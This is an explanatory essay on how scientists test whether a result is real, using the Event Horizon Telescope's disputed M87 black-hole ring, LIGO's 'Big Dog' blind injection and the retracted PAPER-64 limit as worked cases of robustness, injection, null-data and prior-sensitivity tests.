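The formula applies to averages of numbers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a ring, shared errors can do more damage. Suppose M87 has no ring, and there is a 5% chance that some shared fault makes every team see one. Without that fault, each team has a separate 5% chance of seeing a ring through its own mistake. Any one team is then wrong 9.75% of the time, and the correlation between two teams' errors is about 0.49. If errors were equally common but independent, all four teams would be wrong together about once in 11,000 cases. With the possible shared fault,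 they are all wrong about once in 20. Even if the teams would always find a real ring, their agreement multiplies the odds that the ring exists by only about 20. Adding more teams would make almost no difference.

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it stays the same when assumptions, methods or people change. Doboszewski and Elder defend the EHT's ring on these grounds, using distinctions from the philosopher Kent Staley. Agreement can be worthless if one of the methods would have given the same answer whatever the data, or if the methods share a faulty assumption. Staley therefore also asks for evidence that the methods stop agreeing on a feature when it is absent. Doboszewski and Elder see the four-team stage mainly as a guard against the habits and hopes of particular people, and rely more on the later work with synthetic data to guard against faults in the methods.

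A broader objection comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued in 1991 that agreement among rival models proves little, since at most one of them can be correct. Galina Weinstein applied this to the Event Horizon Telescope in 2020: if the correct imaging program was never run and would show no shadow, we learn nothing from the other programs' agreement. Doboszewski and Elder reply that an imaging program is more like an instrument than a model of the black hole. It cannot be a true or false description of M87, and several imperfect instruments can all be reliable enough for a particular job.

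This seems right, but instruments can share a fault too. Doboszewski and Elder discuss a case in which simulations of dark matter agreed because they shared a numerical artefact. They think a shared artefact is very unlikely for the EHT, because CLEAN and regularized maximum likelihood have so little in common. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper on the history and philosophy of the array's planned successor, likewise warns that simulations can look robust without being reliable. The main critics of the ring think the fault is in the coverage, and using different algorithms offers less protection against that, because they all have to work with the same coverage.

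### The case that the ring is an artefact

Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the EHT's public data on M87 and found no ring. They argue that the EHT's ring comes from the array's point spread function, the picture one would get of a single point of light by adding up the stripes that the array measured. Complete coverage would give a point, but gaps in the coverage add false peaks, called sidelobes, around the central peak. Every real feature in the sky produces a copy of this pattern, which imaging methods have to remove.

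Miyoshi and colleagues calculated the pattern for the first night on M87. The nearest sidelobes were about 45 microarcseconds from the central peak and more than 70% as high. The EHT's ring is 42 ± 3 microarcseconds across. The array also made few measurements of stripes with a spacing near 42 microarcseconds, and none between 44 and 46. Miyoshi's group argues that the imaging teams removed the pattern incompletely and mistook what was left for a ring.

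They later found a similar match for Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which the EHT had also imaged as a ring. *An Independent Hybrid Imaging of Sgr A\** (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2024) compares a sidelobe spacing of 49.09 microarcseconds with the EHT's estimate of 48.7 ± 7 for the shadow. *Black hole ring images from PSF structures* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2024) treats the two matches as evidence that both rings are artefacts. But the matches are less striking than they look, because real rings would also have been about the size of the sidelobe spacing. The EHT's resolution is about 20 microarcseconds, its sidelobes lie a few tens of microarcseconds out, and astronomers chose these two black holes because their shadows should be just large enough for the array to resolve.

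Miyoshi and colleagues also tried to produce a ring from data that contained none. In the M87 paper, they simulated the array's measurements of a single point, without noise. They calibrated the simulated data by assuming that the source looked like the EHT's ring, then ran CLEAN inside a circle 60 microarcseconds across. This produced a ring, but assuming two points instead produced two points. The experiment shows that calibration can impose whatever shape an analyst assumes, which is a serious danger with so few telescopes, but it is weaker evidence that the gaps in coverage favour rings.

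Some of Miyoshi and colleagues' other simulations count against the idea that the EHT's software creates rings. They tested the CLEAN program that the EHT had published and used for some of its images. It returned a point both for simulated data from a single point and for pure noise. It also blurred several thin rings of about the size of the reported ring, which would be odd for a program that creates rings. But when the simulated source was a bright core with a fainter knot about 32 microarcseconds away, the program lost the knot in 11 of 12 versions. That failure matters because Miyoshi and colleagues think M87 has a core and a knot.

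Their evidence about the field of view is harder to dismiss. The published program lets CLEAN place light only inside a circle 60 microarcseconds across. When they removed this limit, the ring broke up and a core and knot appeared. They also calibrated the real data to the EHT's ring, which should have favoured a ring, and widened the circle in steps. The ring was still recognisable at 120 microarcseconds, but at 240 an elongated bright spot had replaced it. If the data strongly supported a ring, one would not expect it to depend on excluding light from outside a small circle.

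Their own image shows a core and a knot 33 microarcseconds apart, a third feature to the west, and emission along the galaxy's known jet. They argue that it fits the data better than the ring does. Over the first two days, the normalised residuals for visibility strength (the mismatches between image and data) had a scatter of 0.54 for their image and 0.93 for the ring. However, they had calibrated the data to each image before comparing them, so the data were no longer independent of the image, as they acknowledge. Closure phases are a fairer test because station errors cancel out of them. The two images did about equally well on these, with a scatter of 40.5 degrees for the core and knot and 38.5 degrees for the ring.

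A better fit to the data would not settle whether a feature is real. *Hierarchical Interferometric Bayesian Imaging* (2025) applied a Bayesian method to the same 2017 observations and found that the single most probable image fitted the data too closely, following the noise and acquiring significant artefacts. The ring appeared reliably across the range of plausible images, along with some extended emission to the southwest. However, some of the paper's images of M87 were made with a ring-shaped prior, so they are weaker evidence that the ring exists than images made without one.

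Miyoshi and colleagues' only evidence for their core and knot was at first the structure's fit to the EHT data. They acknowledge this in a 2024 sequel with the same main title, *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, where they compare the structure with observations at a longer wavelength. In the 2022 paper, they note that the western feature disappears if CLEAN can place light anywhere, so their image, too, depends on the choice of field.

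Critics of the EHT's black hole image say that every researcher in the field could calculate the expected size of the shadow, so all four teams were looking for a ring or an arc about 40 microarcseconds across and managed to "find the desired illusion in the sampling bias". They say a proper blind test would use people who don't know what the black hole should look like. The EHT's teams were not blind in that sense. But a shared hope of finding a ring does not explain one by itself. It would have to influence particular choices, such as the field of view or the image used for calibration, and other people can vary those choices.

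### Replies and reanalyses

The first reply, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's short *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, attributes the core and knot to a misunderstanding of the data and the EHT's methods. It says that the 2017 observations can't constrain the large-scale jet and that rings appear under a broad range of assumptions, including different fields of view. It presents no new test of wide fields, but cites four outside analyses that recovered the ring.

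*Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), by Miyoshi and colleagues, disputed that those four analyses were really independent. One of them, by Chris Carilli and Nithyanandan Thyagarajan, had used the traditional approach of guessing an image, calibrating the data to it, making a new image and repeating. This produced a ring when they started from a ring, but when they started from a point it produced something that Miyoshi and colleagues considered very close to the core and knot in their own image. Another of the four, by Patel and colleagues, set out to reproduce the EHT's published image, which is a good way to catch software mistakes but not wrong assumptions.

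The Collaboration gave more detail two years later, when it replied to the paper on Sagittarius A\*. Its *Response to An Independent Analysis of EHTC Imaging of Sgr A\** points out that Miyoshi and colleagues calibrate first to a point, which pulls the result towards a compact bright spot. It also objects that they produced their false ring by first calibrating to a ring, which the EHT's methods don't do. Taken with Carilli and Thyagarajan's results, this suggests that the traditional approach can produce either picture, depending on the shape the analyst first calibrates to. That undermines the core and knot as much as it undermines any ring made in the same way.

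The Collaboration also argues that if the point spread function's sidelobes forced rings on the results, they should do so for other sources too. But the EHT's methods have produced long jets and bright cores for other galaxies. They have also recovered patterns that are not rings in the polarised light of M87 and Sagittarius A\*, and that light has the same point spread function as the disputed images. This is the kind of evidence Staley asks for, with real data in place of simulations.

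Sagittarius A\* is harder to image than M87 because its light changes within tens of minutes, while an observation takes about 12 hours. The Collaboration says that Miyoshi and colleagues ignored this variation entirely. That is a little unfair, since they used files in which the EHT had already corrected for changes in total brightness, but this correction can't undo changes in shape. The Collaboration claims less certainty about Sagittarius A\* than about M87. It does not completely rule out shapes other than a ring, and 2% of the images it considered suitable had no ring. The 2% is a share of the images it made, so it isn't the probability that there is no ring.

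In November 2026, Lai and colleagues published a test of M87 that avoids several of the disputed choices. They used only closure quantities, so they did not need to calibrate the data to an assumed image. Their program, a diffusion model trained on images unrelated to astronomy, also requires no starting image. They ran it on eight nights of EHT data with three fields of view, 128, 225 and 450 microarcseconds wide. On the best night from each of three years, the typical image was a ring of the same size at every field of view. The average diameter over all eight nights was 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds.

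This is the most direct answer so far to the field-of-view objection, because Miyoshi and colleagues had seen the ring vanish at 450 microarcseconds. Lai and colleagues suggest this may be because the earlier test used data from 5 April 2017, since their own images also occasionally showed a less distinct ring on nights with poorer data. Their results also give the critics some support. The EHT's imaging program `eht-imaging` starts from a blurred spot 40 microarcseconds wide, and it produced repeated ghost images when they started it from spots of 80 to 120 microarcseconds instead.

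The team's method is more independent of the earlier work than its membership is, since Thyagarajan co-wrote one of the four reanalyses from 2022. Like everyone else, the team also had to use the EHT's measurements, including their gaps. But its method finds a ring in M87 without a narrow field of view or a ring-shaped calibration, so critics can no longer attribute the ring to either.

### New observations

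Reanalysis cannot detect a fault in the 2017 measurements themselves. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of BICEP2, an experiment whose team announced in 2014 that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the early universe. The team had relied on a faulty model of dust in our galaxy, and dust could account for the whole signal. Data from another instrument, the Planck satellite, exposed the error within the year. No other array can observe M87 at the EHT's resolution, so the nearest substitute for an independent instrument is the EHT observing again with different telescopes.

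The array changed in 2018, when a telescope in Greenland joined, and again in 2021, when telescopes in Arizona and France joined and the one in Mexico dropped out. Each change altered the spatial frequencies the array measured and therefore the sidelobes. Akiyama, Albentosa-Ruíz and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon-scale variability of M87\*, from 2017–2021 EHT observations*, report that the 2018 data gave a diameter of 42 microarcseconds, with an uncertainty of 2 or 3. Their own analysis used two calibration procedures and seven imaging programs, and found a persistent diameter of 43.9 ± 0.6 microarcseconds across 2017, 2018 and 2021. If the ring were an artifact of the 2017 sidelobes, it should have changed when the sidelobes did.

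Between 2017 and 2018, the brightest part of the ring shifted by about 30 degrees anticlockwise, as simulations of turbulent gas had suggested it might. Analysts of the 2018 data had already seen the first picture, so if they were merely reproducing what they expected, they might have put the bright spot in its original position. The 2021 data also provided the EHT's first constraints on light from the jet outside the ring. Miyoshi and colleagues had cited the missing jet as evidence against the original image, while the Collaboration had said that its 2017 coverage could not constrain the jet's light.

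Doboszewski and Elder, writing before the 2021 results appeared, consider repeat observations by the same collaboration much weaker evidence than confirmation by another group with another instrument. In terms of the formula, the results from different years are correlated because they share most of the telescopes, many of the people and some of the software. But the weather, noise and gaps in coverage differed each year, so the correlation is lower for the fault that the critics describe. This evidence suggests that a fourth year of observations with a new set of telescopes would strengthen the case for the ring more than a fifth team analysing the data from 11 April 2017.

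### When teams disagree

Separate teams can also show that a dataset does not settle a question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

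Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Some teams found that it did, some found that it increased support, and many found no clear effect. The teams' recorded choices of method explained only a small part of the variation in their results. Anyone who had hired just one team would have received a confident-looking estimate and no sign that other teams' results differed. Relying on one AI analyst carries the same risk.

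The four M87 teams also disagreed about how thick and how bright the ring was. Lai and colleagues later compared several imaging methods and found that the ring's diameter hardly changed, but its width and the darkness of its centre depended heavily on the method. One CLEAN program, for example, blurs its images by 20 microarcseconds at the end, which makes any ring look thicker. They conclude that the published values for the width and central darkness probably do not describe M87 itself.

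## Tests with planted signals and with empty data

In an injection test, an analyst plants a known signal in the data, or simulates the data that a known object would produce, and checks whether the analysis recovers it. This measures how often a method misses a signal and how much it distorts the signals it finds. For example, nobody knows the true width of M87's ring, but astronomers can test how accurately an imaging method measures width by using simulated data from an object whose width they chose. In a null-data test, the analyst runs the method on data that contain no effect, such as the pure noise that averaged into Einstein's face, and counts the findings, all of which are false.

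The left-bright prior from the two-pixel problem passes one of these tests and fails the other. If an analyst plants the picture (8, 2), the instrument reads 10 and the method correctly returns (8, 2). If the analyst plants the even picture (5, 5), the instrument again reads 10 and the method again returns (8, 2), which has a contrast of 6, although the planted picture has none. An analyst who planted only left-bright pictures would not notice the problem.

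### The Event Horizon Telescope's planted shapes

After comparing the four teams' images, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration wanted to rely less on expert judgement when choosing its final imaging settings, so it made artificial data from four simple shapes. Two were a ring 44 microarcseconds across and a crescent of the same size, brightest in the south. The other two, a filled disk 70 microarcseconds across and a pair of blurred spots about 32 microarcseconds apart, had no ring. The Collaboration added a rough model of the galaxy's jet to each shape.

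The Collaboration chose these shapes because they would produce data like M87's, with two minima in signal strength and a peak between them. It calculated what the array would have measured for each shape on each of the four nights in 2017. It then added noise, scrambled the phases and gave every station its own calibration errors, with larger ones for the telescope in Mexico, which was known to be poorly calibrated.

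The Collaboration next surveyed the settings of its three imaging programs, one based on CLEAN and two on regularized maximum likelihood. In each program, an analyst must choose settings such as the total brightness of the compact region, the area in which light may appear, or the weight given to smoothness. The Collaboration tried every combination on a coarse grid, including values that it expected to work badly. There were 1,008 combinations for the CLEAN program, 37,500 for `eht-imaging` and 10,800 for the third program, SMILI. It used each combination to make images from the real M87 data and from the planted shapes.

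To pass, a combination first had to fit the real data reasonably well on all four nights, with misfit scores below 2. Its images of the planted shapes then had to resemble the originals. The Collaboration measured the resemblance by how much one would have to blur the original to change it as much as the reconstruction did. This blur, averaged over the four shapes, had to be less than the array's resolution of about 25 microarcseconds. For CLEAN, 30 combinations passed, along with 1,572 for `eht-imaging` and 529 for SMILI, or between 3% and 5% of those tried. The Collaboration then used the best combination from each program to make a final image of M87 for each night. All twelve images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across.

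Because two of the four shapes were rings or nearly so, settings that reproduced them well might produce rings from any data. To test for this, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration left out each shape in turn, chose settings using the other three, and used those settings to reconstruct the missing shape. When it chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the double source, all three programs still reconstructed a disk from the disk's data.

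### Why the disk matters

A program that drew a ring whatever the data would do very well on planted rings. The planted rings therefore can't show that a program doesn't invent them. By Bayes' rule, seeing a ring in an image multiplies the odds that the ring is real by

P(image shows a ring | ring) / P(image shows a ring | no ring)

The planted ring and crescent help estimate the numerator of this fraction, and the disk and double source help estimate the denominator. Both the numerator and the denominator are 1 for a program that always draws rings, so its image of M87 would not change the odds.

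Leaving out the disk was also a harder test than leaving out the ring. When the Collaboration removed the ring, the crescent of the same size could still guide the selection, but nothing similar remained when it removed the disk.

The programs reproduced some shapes better than others. With its final settings, `eht-imaging` reproduced the ring with the equivalent of 9.4 microarcseconds of blur and the disk with 18.0. It is evidently better at rings than at disks, but its images still distinguish the two. The double source matters because it resembles the core and knot that Miyoshi and colleagues see in M87. All three programs recovered the planted pair to within the array's resolution. This doesn't guarantee that they would recover every pair, since the CLEAN program lost fainter knots in Miyoshi's simulations.

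An injection test also assumes that the planted cases resemble the real one in whatever affects the method's performance, which the test itself can't establish. The EHT's shapes didn't match M87 in every respect. For instance, the ring and the disk are symmetrical, so their closure phases are all 0 or 180 degrees, while M87's are not.

The size of the shapes is a more serious concern. Apart from the added jet, all four fit inside a region 70 microarcseconds across, so tests on them can hardly penalise a program for ignoring light farther out. The survey of the CLEAN program tried circular windows from 40 to 100 microarcseconds wide. Nearly half the surviving combinations used a 60-microarcsecond window, and none used the widest. The Collaboration had also set up the window using the structure common to its early images of M87 as a guide, so the second stage wasn't entirely independent of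 the first.

The Collaboration replied to this concern in the original paper. If M87 had bright, compact features farther out, they would make the visibilities vary over time in a way that an image with too small a field couldn't fit. Requiring images to fit the real data should therefore have eliminated settings with too small a field. This argument holds for bright features but is less reassuring for faint ones, especially as the CLEAN images needed an allowance for 10% systematic error to pass the check. Lai and colleagues later gave a stronger reply by finding the ring with much wider fields of view.

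The EHT has since added a blinded test, used in its study of the 2017, 2018 and 2021 observations. Akiyama and colleagues took an image from a physical simulation of gas around a black hole and generated the data that each year's array would have recorded from it. Analysts who did not know the true image then reconstructed it from these data with seven imaging methods. The researchers compared measurements from the reconstructions, such as the ring's size and polarisation, with those from the original. They concluded that the methods were reliable for all three versions of the array.

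The 2019 tests on known shapes were not blinded in this way. But the hidden image in the blinded test was of a black hole with a ring, so that test shows how accurately the methods measure a ring. The evidence that they don't produce a ring that isn't there still comes mainly from tests on shapes without one, such as the disk.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a method fails in a fraction p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a long clean record unlikely, so the record sets a limit on p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. This leaves a 95% upper bound of

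p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for small n, and for two tests it gives an impossible 150%.

| Tests without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A method that finds nothing in 100 empty datasets could still produce a false finding about 3% of the time, and one that finds nothing in four could do so as much as 53% of the time. These are the highest rates the tests can't exclude, and the true rates may be far lower. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 empty datasets with no false findings.

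Four planted shapes are therefore a small sample, and only two of them could have exposed an invented ring. Running three programs on four nights of simulated data gives twelve images of one disk, but these aren't independent tests, since a weakness in the array's coverage could affect them all. Strictly, the formula doesn't apply, because it assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases one cares about. The Collaboration picked its shapes by hand, so nobody can convert the EHT's success into a failure rate. Picking by hand can still be an advantage, because a disk whose data share the minima of M87's is a better test than dozens of shapes that no program would mistake for a ring.

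### The Big Dog

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has tested its people as well as its software. Its detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, each have two perpendicular arms 4 kilometres long, and use lasers to measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths. A passing gravitational wave, which is a distortion of space from an event such as the merger of two black holes, lengthens one arm and shortens the other.

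*Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to plant a signal. A software injection adds the signal to the recorded data and is easy to repeat many times. A hardware injection moves a mirror at the end of one of the detector's arms, so it tests the detector as well as the analysis. The detector doesn't respond exactly as it would to a real wave, but the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies. A blind injection is a hardware injection that only a small team knows about.

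Before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, the analysts at LIGO and Virgo, a detector in Italy, agreed that a few colleagues could secretly plant signals during an observing run. The colleagues might plant one, several or none, and the details would stay in a sealed envelope until the searches were complete. According to LIGO's account, a strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010, and the analysts saw it within about a minute. Its frequency rose, as expected when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. The analysts called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

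The analysts knew that the signal might be fake, but they worked as if it were real. They alerted several robotic telescopes and the Swift space telescope, which found no afterglow. They searched for a fault that could have affected detectors thousands of kilometres apart and found no plausible one. They first estimated the chance that noise was responsible at "much less than 1%", and after more work they agreed that noise might produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing evidence for the first direct detection, and a separate committee checked it. The collaborations then voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish.

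On 14 March 2011, six months after the signal known as the Big Dog arrived, about 300 people gathered in Arcadia, California, and another 100 watched by video. Jay Marx opened the envelope and told them that the signal was a blind injection. They still drank champagne, Weinstein (2017) recalls in the talk *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*.

Weinstein argues that the possibility of a fake signal was valuable in itself, because it gave people who badly wanted a discovery a reason to doubt it. People tempted to dismiss the signal as a fake couldn't be sure of that either. The four EHT teams had no comparable reason to doubt their ring.

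The exercise also exposed several faults. The analysts had concluded that two black holes merged, but the planted signal represented a black hole and a neutron star, and its position in the sky was nowhere near Canis Major. Within hours they traced both errors to the injection. The team that planted the signal had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign in the data for one detector, which shifted the apparent position in the sky. The analysts recovered the right values after allowing for these mistakes, but by then they already knew what those values were.

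Some of the searches missed the signal. Hayama (2011), in *Blind Injection Studies in LVC*, describes how a burst of noise in the Livingston detector, nine seconds before the signal, disrupted two analyses. One misestimated the background. The other selected the noise instead of the signal, though it showed the signal clearly when someone directed it to the right moment in the data. A third search, for short bursts of any shape, picked up the event but estimated that noise would produce something similar once every 3.27 years, which fell short of its detection threshold of once in eight years. The search that reached once in 7,000 years was looking specifically for mergers, and its assumptions about the shape of a signal made it far more sensitive to this one.

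The same observing run included a planted signal from an imaginary spinning neutron star. Hayama reports that someone revealed the signal before the analysis was finished. The signal lasted about 20 days, which was too short for the existing search to detect with its usual settings, but a narrower follow-up search found it.

The Big Dog provides almost no information about how often LIGO would miss a merger, because with n = 1 the formula allows a failure rate of up to 95%. Scientists measure that rate with large numbers of software injections. The blind injection tested things that software injections don't, such as whether the alerts went out, how a committee weighed the evidence, and what standard of proof hundreds of people could agree on.

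LIGO later stopped using blind injections. Biwer and colleagues write that there were none in the first run of the upgraded detectors, which began in 2015, and no plans for any in later runs. The reasons were probably practical. A secret injection sends telescopes to search a patch of sky where nothing has happened, and it can delay real discoveries while everyone waits to learn whether a signal was planted. Rehearsals also became less necessary once real signals began to arrive.

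The memory of the Big Dog still made analysts wary of the first real detection, in September 2015. Weinstein recalls that they didn't immediately believe the assurance that nobody had planted the signal. They inspected the channel that would have carried an injection and found nothing there. They also considered sabotage by a former employee, but couldn't work out how anyone would have hidden the evidence.

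### Making empty data from real data

LIGO's analysts can estimate a rate of once in 7,000 years from detectors that had run for only a few years because they make their own null data. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between Hanford and Livingston, so a real signal must appear in both detectors within that time. If the analysts shift one detector's recording by more than that, any remaining coincidence must be accidental. They can then repeat the search with a different shift, which gives them another set of null data.

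Weinstein explains how far this can go. Shifts have to be at least about 0.1 seconds apart to count as different, and ten days of data contain about 8.6 million such steps. Each shifted copy provides ten days of accidental coincidences, so the copies together represent

8.6 million × 10 days ≈ 236,000 years

of empty data. The records have the noise of the actual detectors, including sudden disturbances that no simple model would predict, which makes them more realistic than simulated noise.

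The shifted copies are not as good as 236,000 years of observation. Every copy reuses the same ten days, so a disturbance that didn't happen in those days can't appear in any of them. The method also assumes that the noise at the two sites is unrelated. If something disturbed both detectors at once, the shift would separate the two disturbances and remove the coincidence that could cause a false detection.

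LIGO had a version of this problem in 2003, when it had two detectors at Hanford and one at Livingston. A search with strict rules, fixed in advance, found one event in all three. A lost pilot had flown a propeller plane low over Hanford, and the plane's noise had entered both detectors there just as the noise at Livingston happened to rise slightly. Microphones on the site had recorded the plane, but nobody had written a rule to exclude aircraft because private planes were not allowed to fly over Hanford.

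A real signal can also contaminate the null data. A strong wave remains in both recordings after the shift, and its signal in either one can coincide by chance with noise in the other. Weinstein calls these chance matches "little dogs". Keeping them makes false alarms look more common than they are, but removing them assumes that the original event was real before the test is done. Weinstein sees no right answer and suggests calculating the false-alarm rate with and without them.

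### A discovery that someone had planted

*GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes an apparent discovery in LIGO's old data. The team reanalysed the 2005–2007 and 2009–2010 runs with modern software to find out how much search methods had improved. The strongest candidate dated from 5 June 2007 and looked like a merger of two neutron stars of 1.82 and 1.24 solar masses. Only the Livingston detector was running at the time. The original searches couldn't have found the candidate because the older software required a signal in at least two detectors.

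The software estimated that noise would produce a candidate at least this strong about once in 1.2 billion years (a rate of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year). The researchers had already excluded the injections on LIGO's public list and checked internal records for any others.

They became suspicious because a burst of noise coincided almost exactly with the moment of the merger. A planted signal that someone had cut off too early would end in a sudden step and could leave such a burst. So they examined recordings of the commands sent to the coils that moved the mirrors. The channel for one arm, which LIGO had used for blind injections, contained a signal whose frequency rose along the same track as the candidate's. They concluded that GW070605 was an undocumented, malformed blind injection. LIGO's public list now includes it.

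The software's statistics were correct. The data contained a signal shaped like a merger, and noise was a very unlikely explanation. But the false-alarm rate measures only how often noise would produce such a candidate, so no rate, however small, could have distinguished a merger from a planted copy of one. To identify the signal as a forgotten injection, the researchers needed a record of what people had done to the detector, and that record was not public.

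Fong and colleagues also point out that an analyst judging by eye might have rejected the candidate for a bad reason, because a plot of the data showed the burst of noise but no visible trace of a merger. Two more candidates have similar plots and low estimated false-alarm rates, about once in 45,000 years and once in 15,000. The mirror commands for those times were zero, as they normally are without an injection. The researchers draw no conclusion about what the two candidates are.

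The forgotten signal also spoiled the researchers' original calculation. They had planned to compare the old and new software by the upper limit each could set on the rate of mergers if it detected none. Such limits use the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. If a search covers a volume V for a time T without a detection, one common form of the 90% upper bound on the rate is 2.303/(VT), with 2.303 in place of the 3 used at 95%. But the new search did find candidates, so the researchers had to set their threshold by leaving out either the one candidate they could explain or all three of the strongest.

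By this measure the two programs were about equally sensitive. The researchers then compared them on clear detections using the Big Dog, a planted signal that represented a merger 9.74 megaparsecs away (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). The old software had given it a false-alarm rate of once in 7,000 years. The new software typically gave that rate to simulated signals about 37 megaparsecs away. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the new software should find about (37/9.74)³, or 55, times as many signals at that level of confidence. This estimate is rough because the old software's figure comes from a single event.

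### When an injection test misses the damage

Between 2015 and 2018, an injection test falsely reassured a team studying the early universe. The Precision Array for Probing the Epoch of Reionization (PAPER), a set of radio antennas in South Africa, searched for faint hydrogen emission from when the first stars and galaxies were forming. This emission started at a wavelength of 21 centimetres and reaches Earth at longer wavelengths. Other radio sources and instrumental effects are together 10,000 to 100,000 times as bright as the hydrogen emission.

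Ali, Parsons and colleagues (2015), in *PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization*, did not detect the hydrogen, but reported that its brightness variations could be no stronger than (22.4 millikelvin)². This limit was low enough for them to argue that something had already heated the gas between the galaxies. An upper limit like this is only valid if the analysis would have preserved a stronger signal. To check, the team planted artificial signals in the data and concluded that the analysis removed a negligible amount of them, when it actually removed about 99.99%.

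The problem came from how the team suppressed contamination. They used the data to find which patterns were strongest across different frequencies, then gave those patterns less weight. Because the data also contained any hydrogen signal, the weights could suppress that signal too, and the injection test was supposed to measure this risk.

*Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum* (Cheng, Parsons and colleagues, 2018) explains why it didn't. Call the original data x and the planted signal e. The power in the weighted sum has a part from x alone, a part from e alone, and a cross-term that involves both. The team had compared only the part from e alone with the planted signal. It ignored the cross-term, reasoning that x and e were unrelated, so their products would average to zero. But the weights came from x and e together, which created a relationship between the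 two. The cross-term was large and negative, and it cancelled most of the planted signal.

An extreme example with two frequency channels shows how this can happen. Suppose the contamination is (10, 0) and the planted signal is (0, 1), so the data are (10, 1). The analyst removes the strongest pattern in the data. With only one reading, that pattern is (10, 1) itself, so removing it also removes the whole planted signal. Now suppose the analyst checks for loss by applying the same filter to the planted signal alone. This removes only the part of (0, 1) that lies along (10, 1) and leaves (−0.099, 0.990), which has 99% of the original power, so the filter seems almost harmless.

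But the filter also turns the contamination into (0.099, −0.990), the exact opposite of what it leaves of the signal. The full sum is

0.99 (contamination) + 0.99 (signal) − 1.98 (cross-term) = 0

PAPER reduced the weight of patterns instead of removing them, and it had many readings, so its loss was only partial. The error in the check was the same.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the team had added the artificial signals after one of the filtering steps, which a real signal would have gone through. Correcting this increased the estimated loss further, though it mattered less than the missing cross-term.

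The strength of the planted signal also mattered. When the researchers planted signals much stronger than the original data, the cross-term was relatively small and the old calculation was nearly right. The cancellation was severe when the two were similar in strength. Someone who tested only with very strong signals, perhaps because they are easier to see, would have missed the problem.

Two other mistakes made the published limit look sound. In an erratum, Ali and colleagues explain that they had underestimated their statistical errors by a factor of about two. Comparing those errors with the noise expected from the instrument should have revealed this, but they had also underestimated the expected noise, by a factor of about three, so the two figures appeared to agree. They retracted the limit and the conclusions about the temperature of the gas.

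Cheng and colleagues corrected the injection test but did not think it was the best basis for a new limit. Even a correct test assumes that the planted signals have the strength and structure of the real one, and nobody had yet measured either. Weighting all the data equally was safer, because the weights could not then adapt to the signal and suppress it. *A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64* (2019) reported the replacement limits. The new limit for almost the same period of cosmic history was (200 mK)², about nine times higher than the original in temperature and 80 times higher in power.

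## Changing the prior to see what survives

An analyst can find out how much of a black hole image depends on the prior by replacing the prior and repeating the analysis. This is called a prior-sensitivity analysis, and unlike a planted-signal test, it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The data and the forward model stay the same, so any change in the posterior comes from the prior. A feature that stays much the same under every prior is stable, and one that changes is unstable. In the two-pixel problem, swapping the left-bright prior for the right-bright one leaves the total at 10 but moves the bright pixel to the other side.

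The EHT's four teams and three imaging programs had also made different assumptions, but their algorithms and handling of the data differed too, so a disagreement about the ring's width could have come from any of the three. Feng and colleagues kept the algorithm and the data the same and changed only the prior.

### Four priors for one black hole

They trained four diffusion models, each on a different collection of images:

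- The photograph prior came from 45,000 small grey pictures of things such as aeroplanes, cars and dogs.
- The gas-simulation prior came from 100,000 images of simulated hot, magnetised gas around a black hole, with a thin ring 35 to 48 microarcseconds across.
- The crescent prior came from 9,070 images of a simpler model of infalling gas, which produces smooth crescents.
- The face prior came from 160,000 photographs of celebrities. Nobody thinks a black hole looks like a celebrity, but the researchers wanted to see what strong and probably wrong assumptions would do.

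Every image filled a square 128 microarcseconds wide. The researchers darkened the edges of the photographs and faces, which left a compact bright region in the middle.

They then needed the posterior for each prior, which is too complicated to write down. They approximated it with a second neural network that generates images, and trained that network to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

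−log likelihood − log prior + (V − V̄)² + log q

The first two terms are small for images that fit the data and are probable under the prior. The third keeps an image's total brightness V near a target V̄, which closure quantities can't do. In the last term, q is the probability the network gives to its own image. This term penalises a network that keeps producing the same few images, so the network has to cover the range of plausible answers.

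The researchers raised the weight of the data gradually from zero, and they note that this schedule may need tuning until the images show the typical features of the prior, such as being centred. Tuning it this way makes each prior's influence easier to see, but it could also make the priors look slightly more influential than they are.

The results can depend on the procedure as well as the prior. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) compares three ways of using diffusion models to image a simulated Sagittarius A\*. One gave blurry images and another gave images that varied far too little, while the paper's own method recovered the ring's diameter and the position of its bright side. Feng and colleagues used one procedure for all four priors, which at least prevents differences between procedures from being mistaken for effects of the prior.

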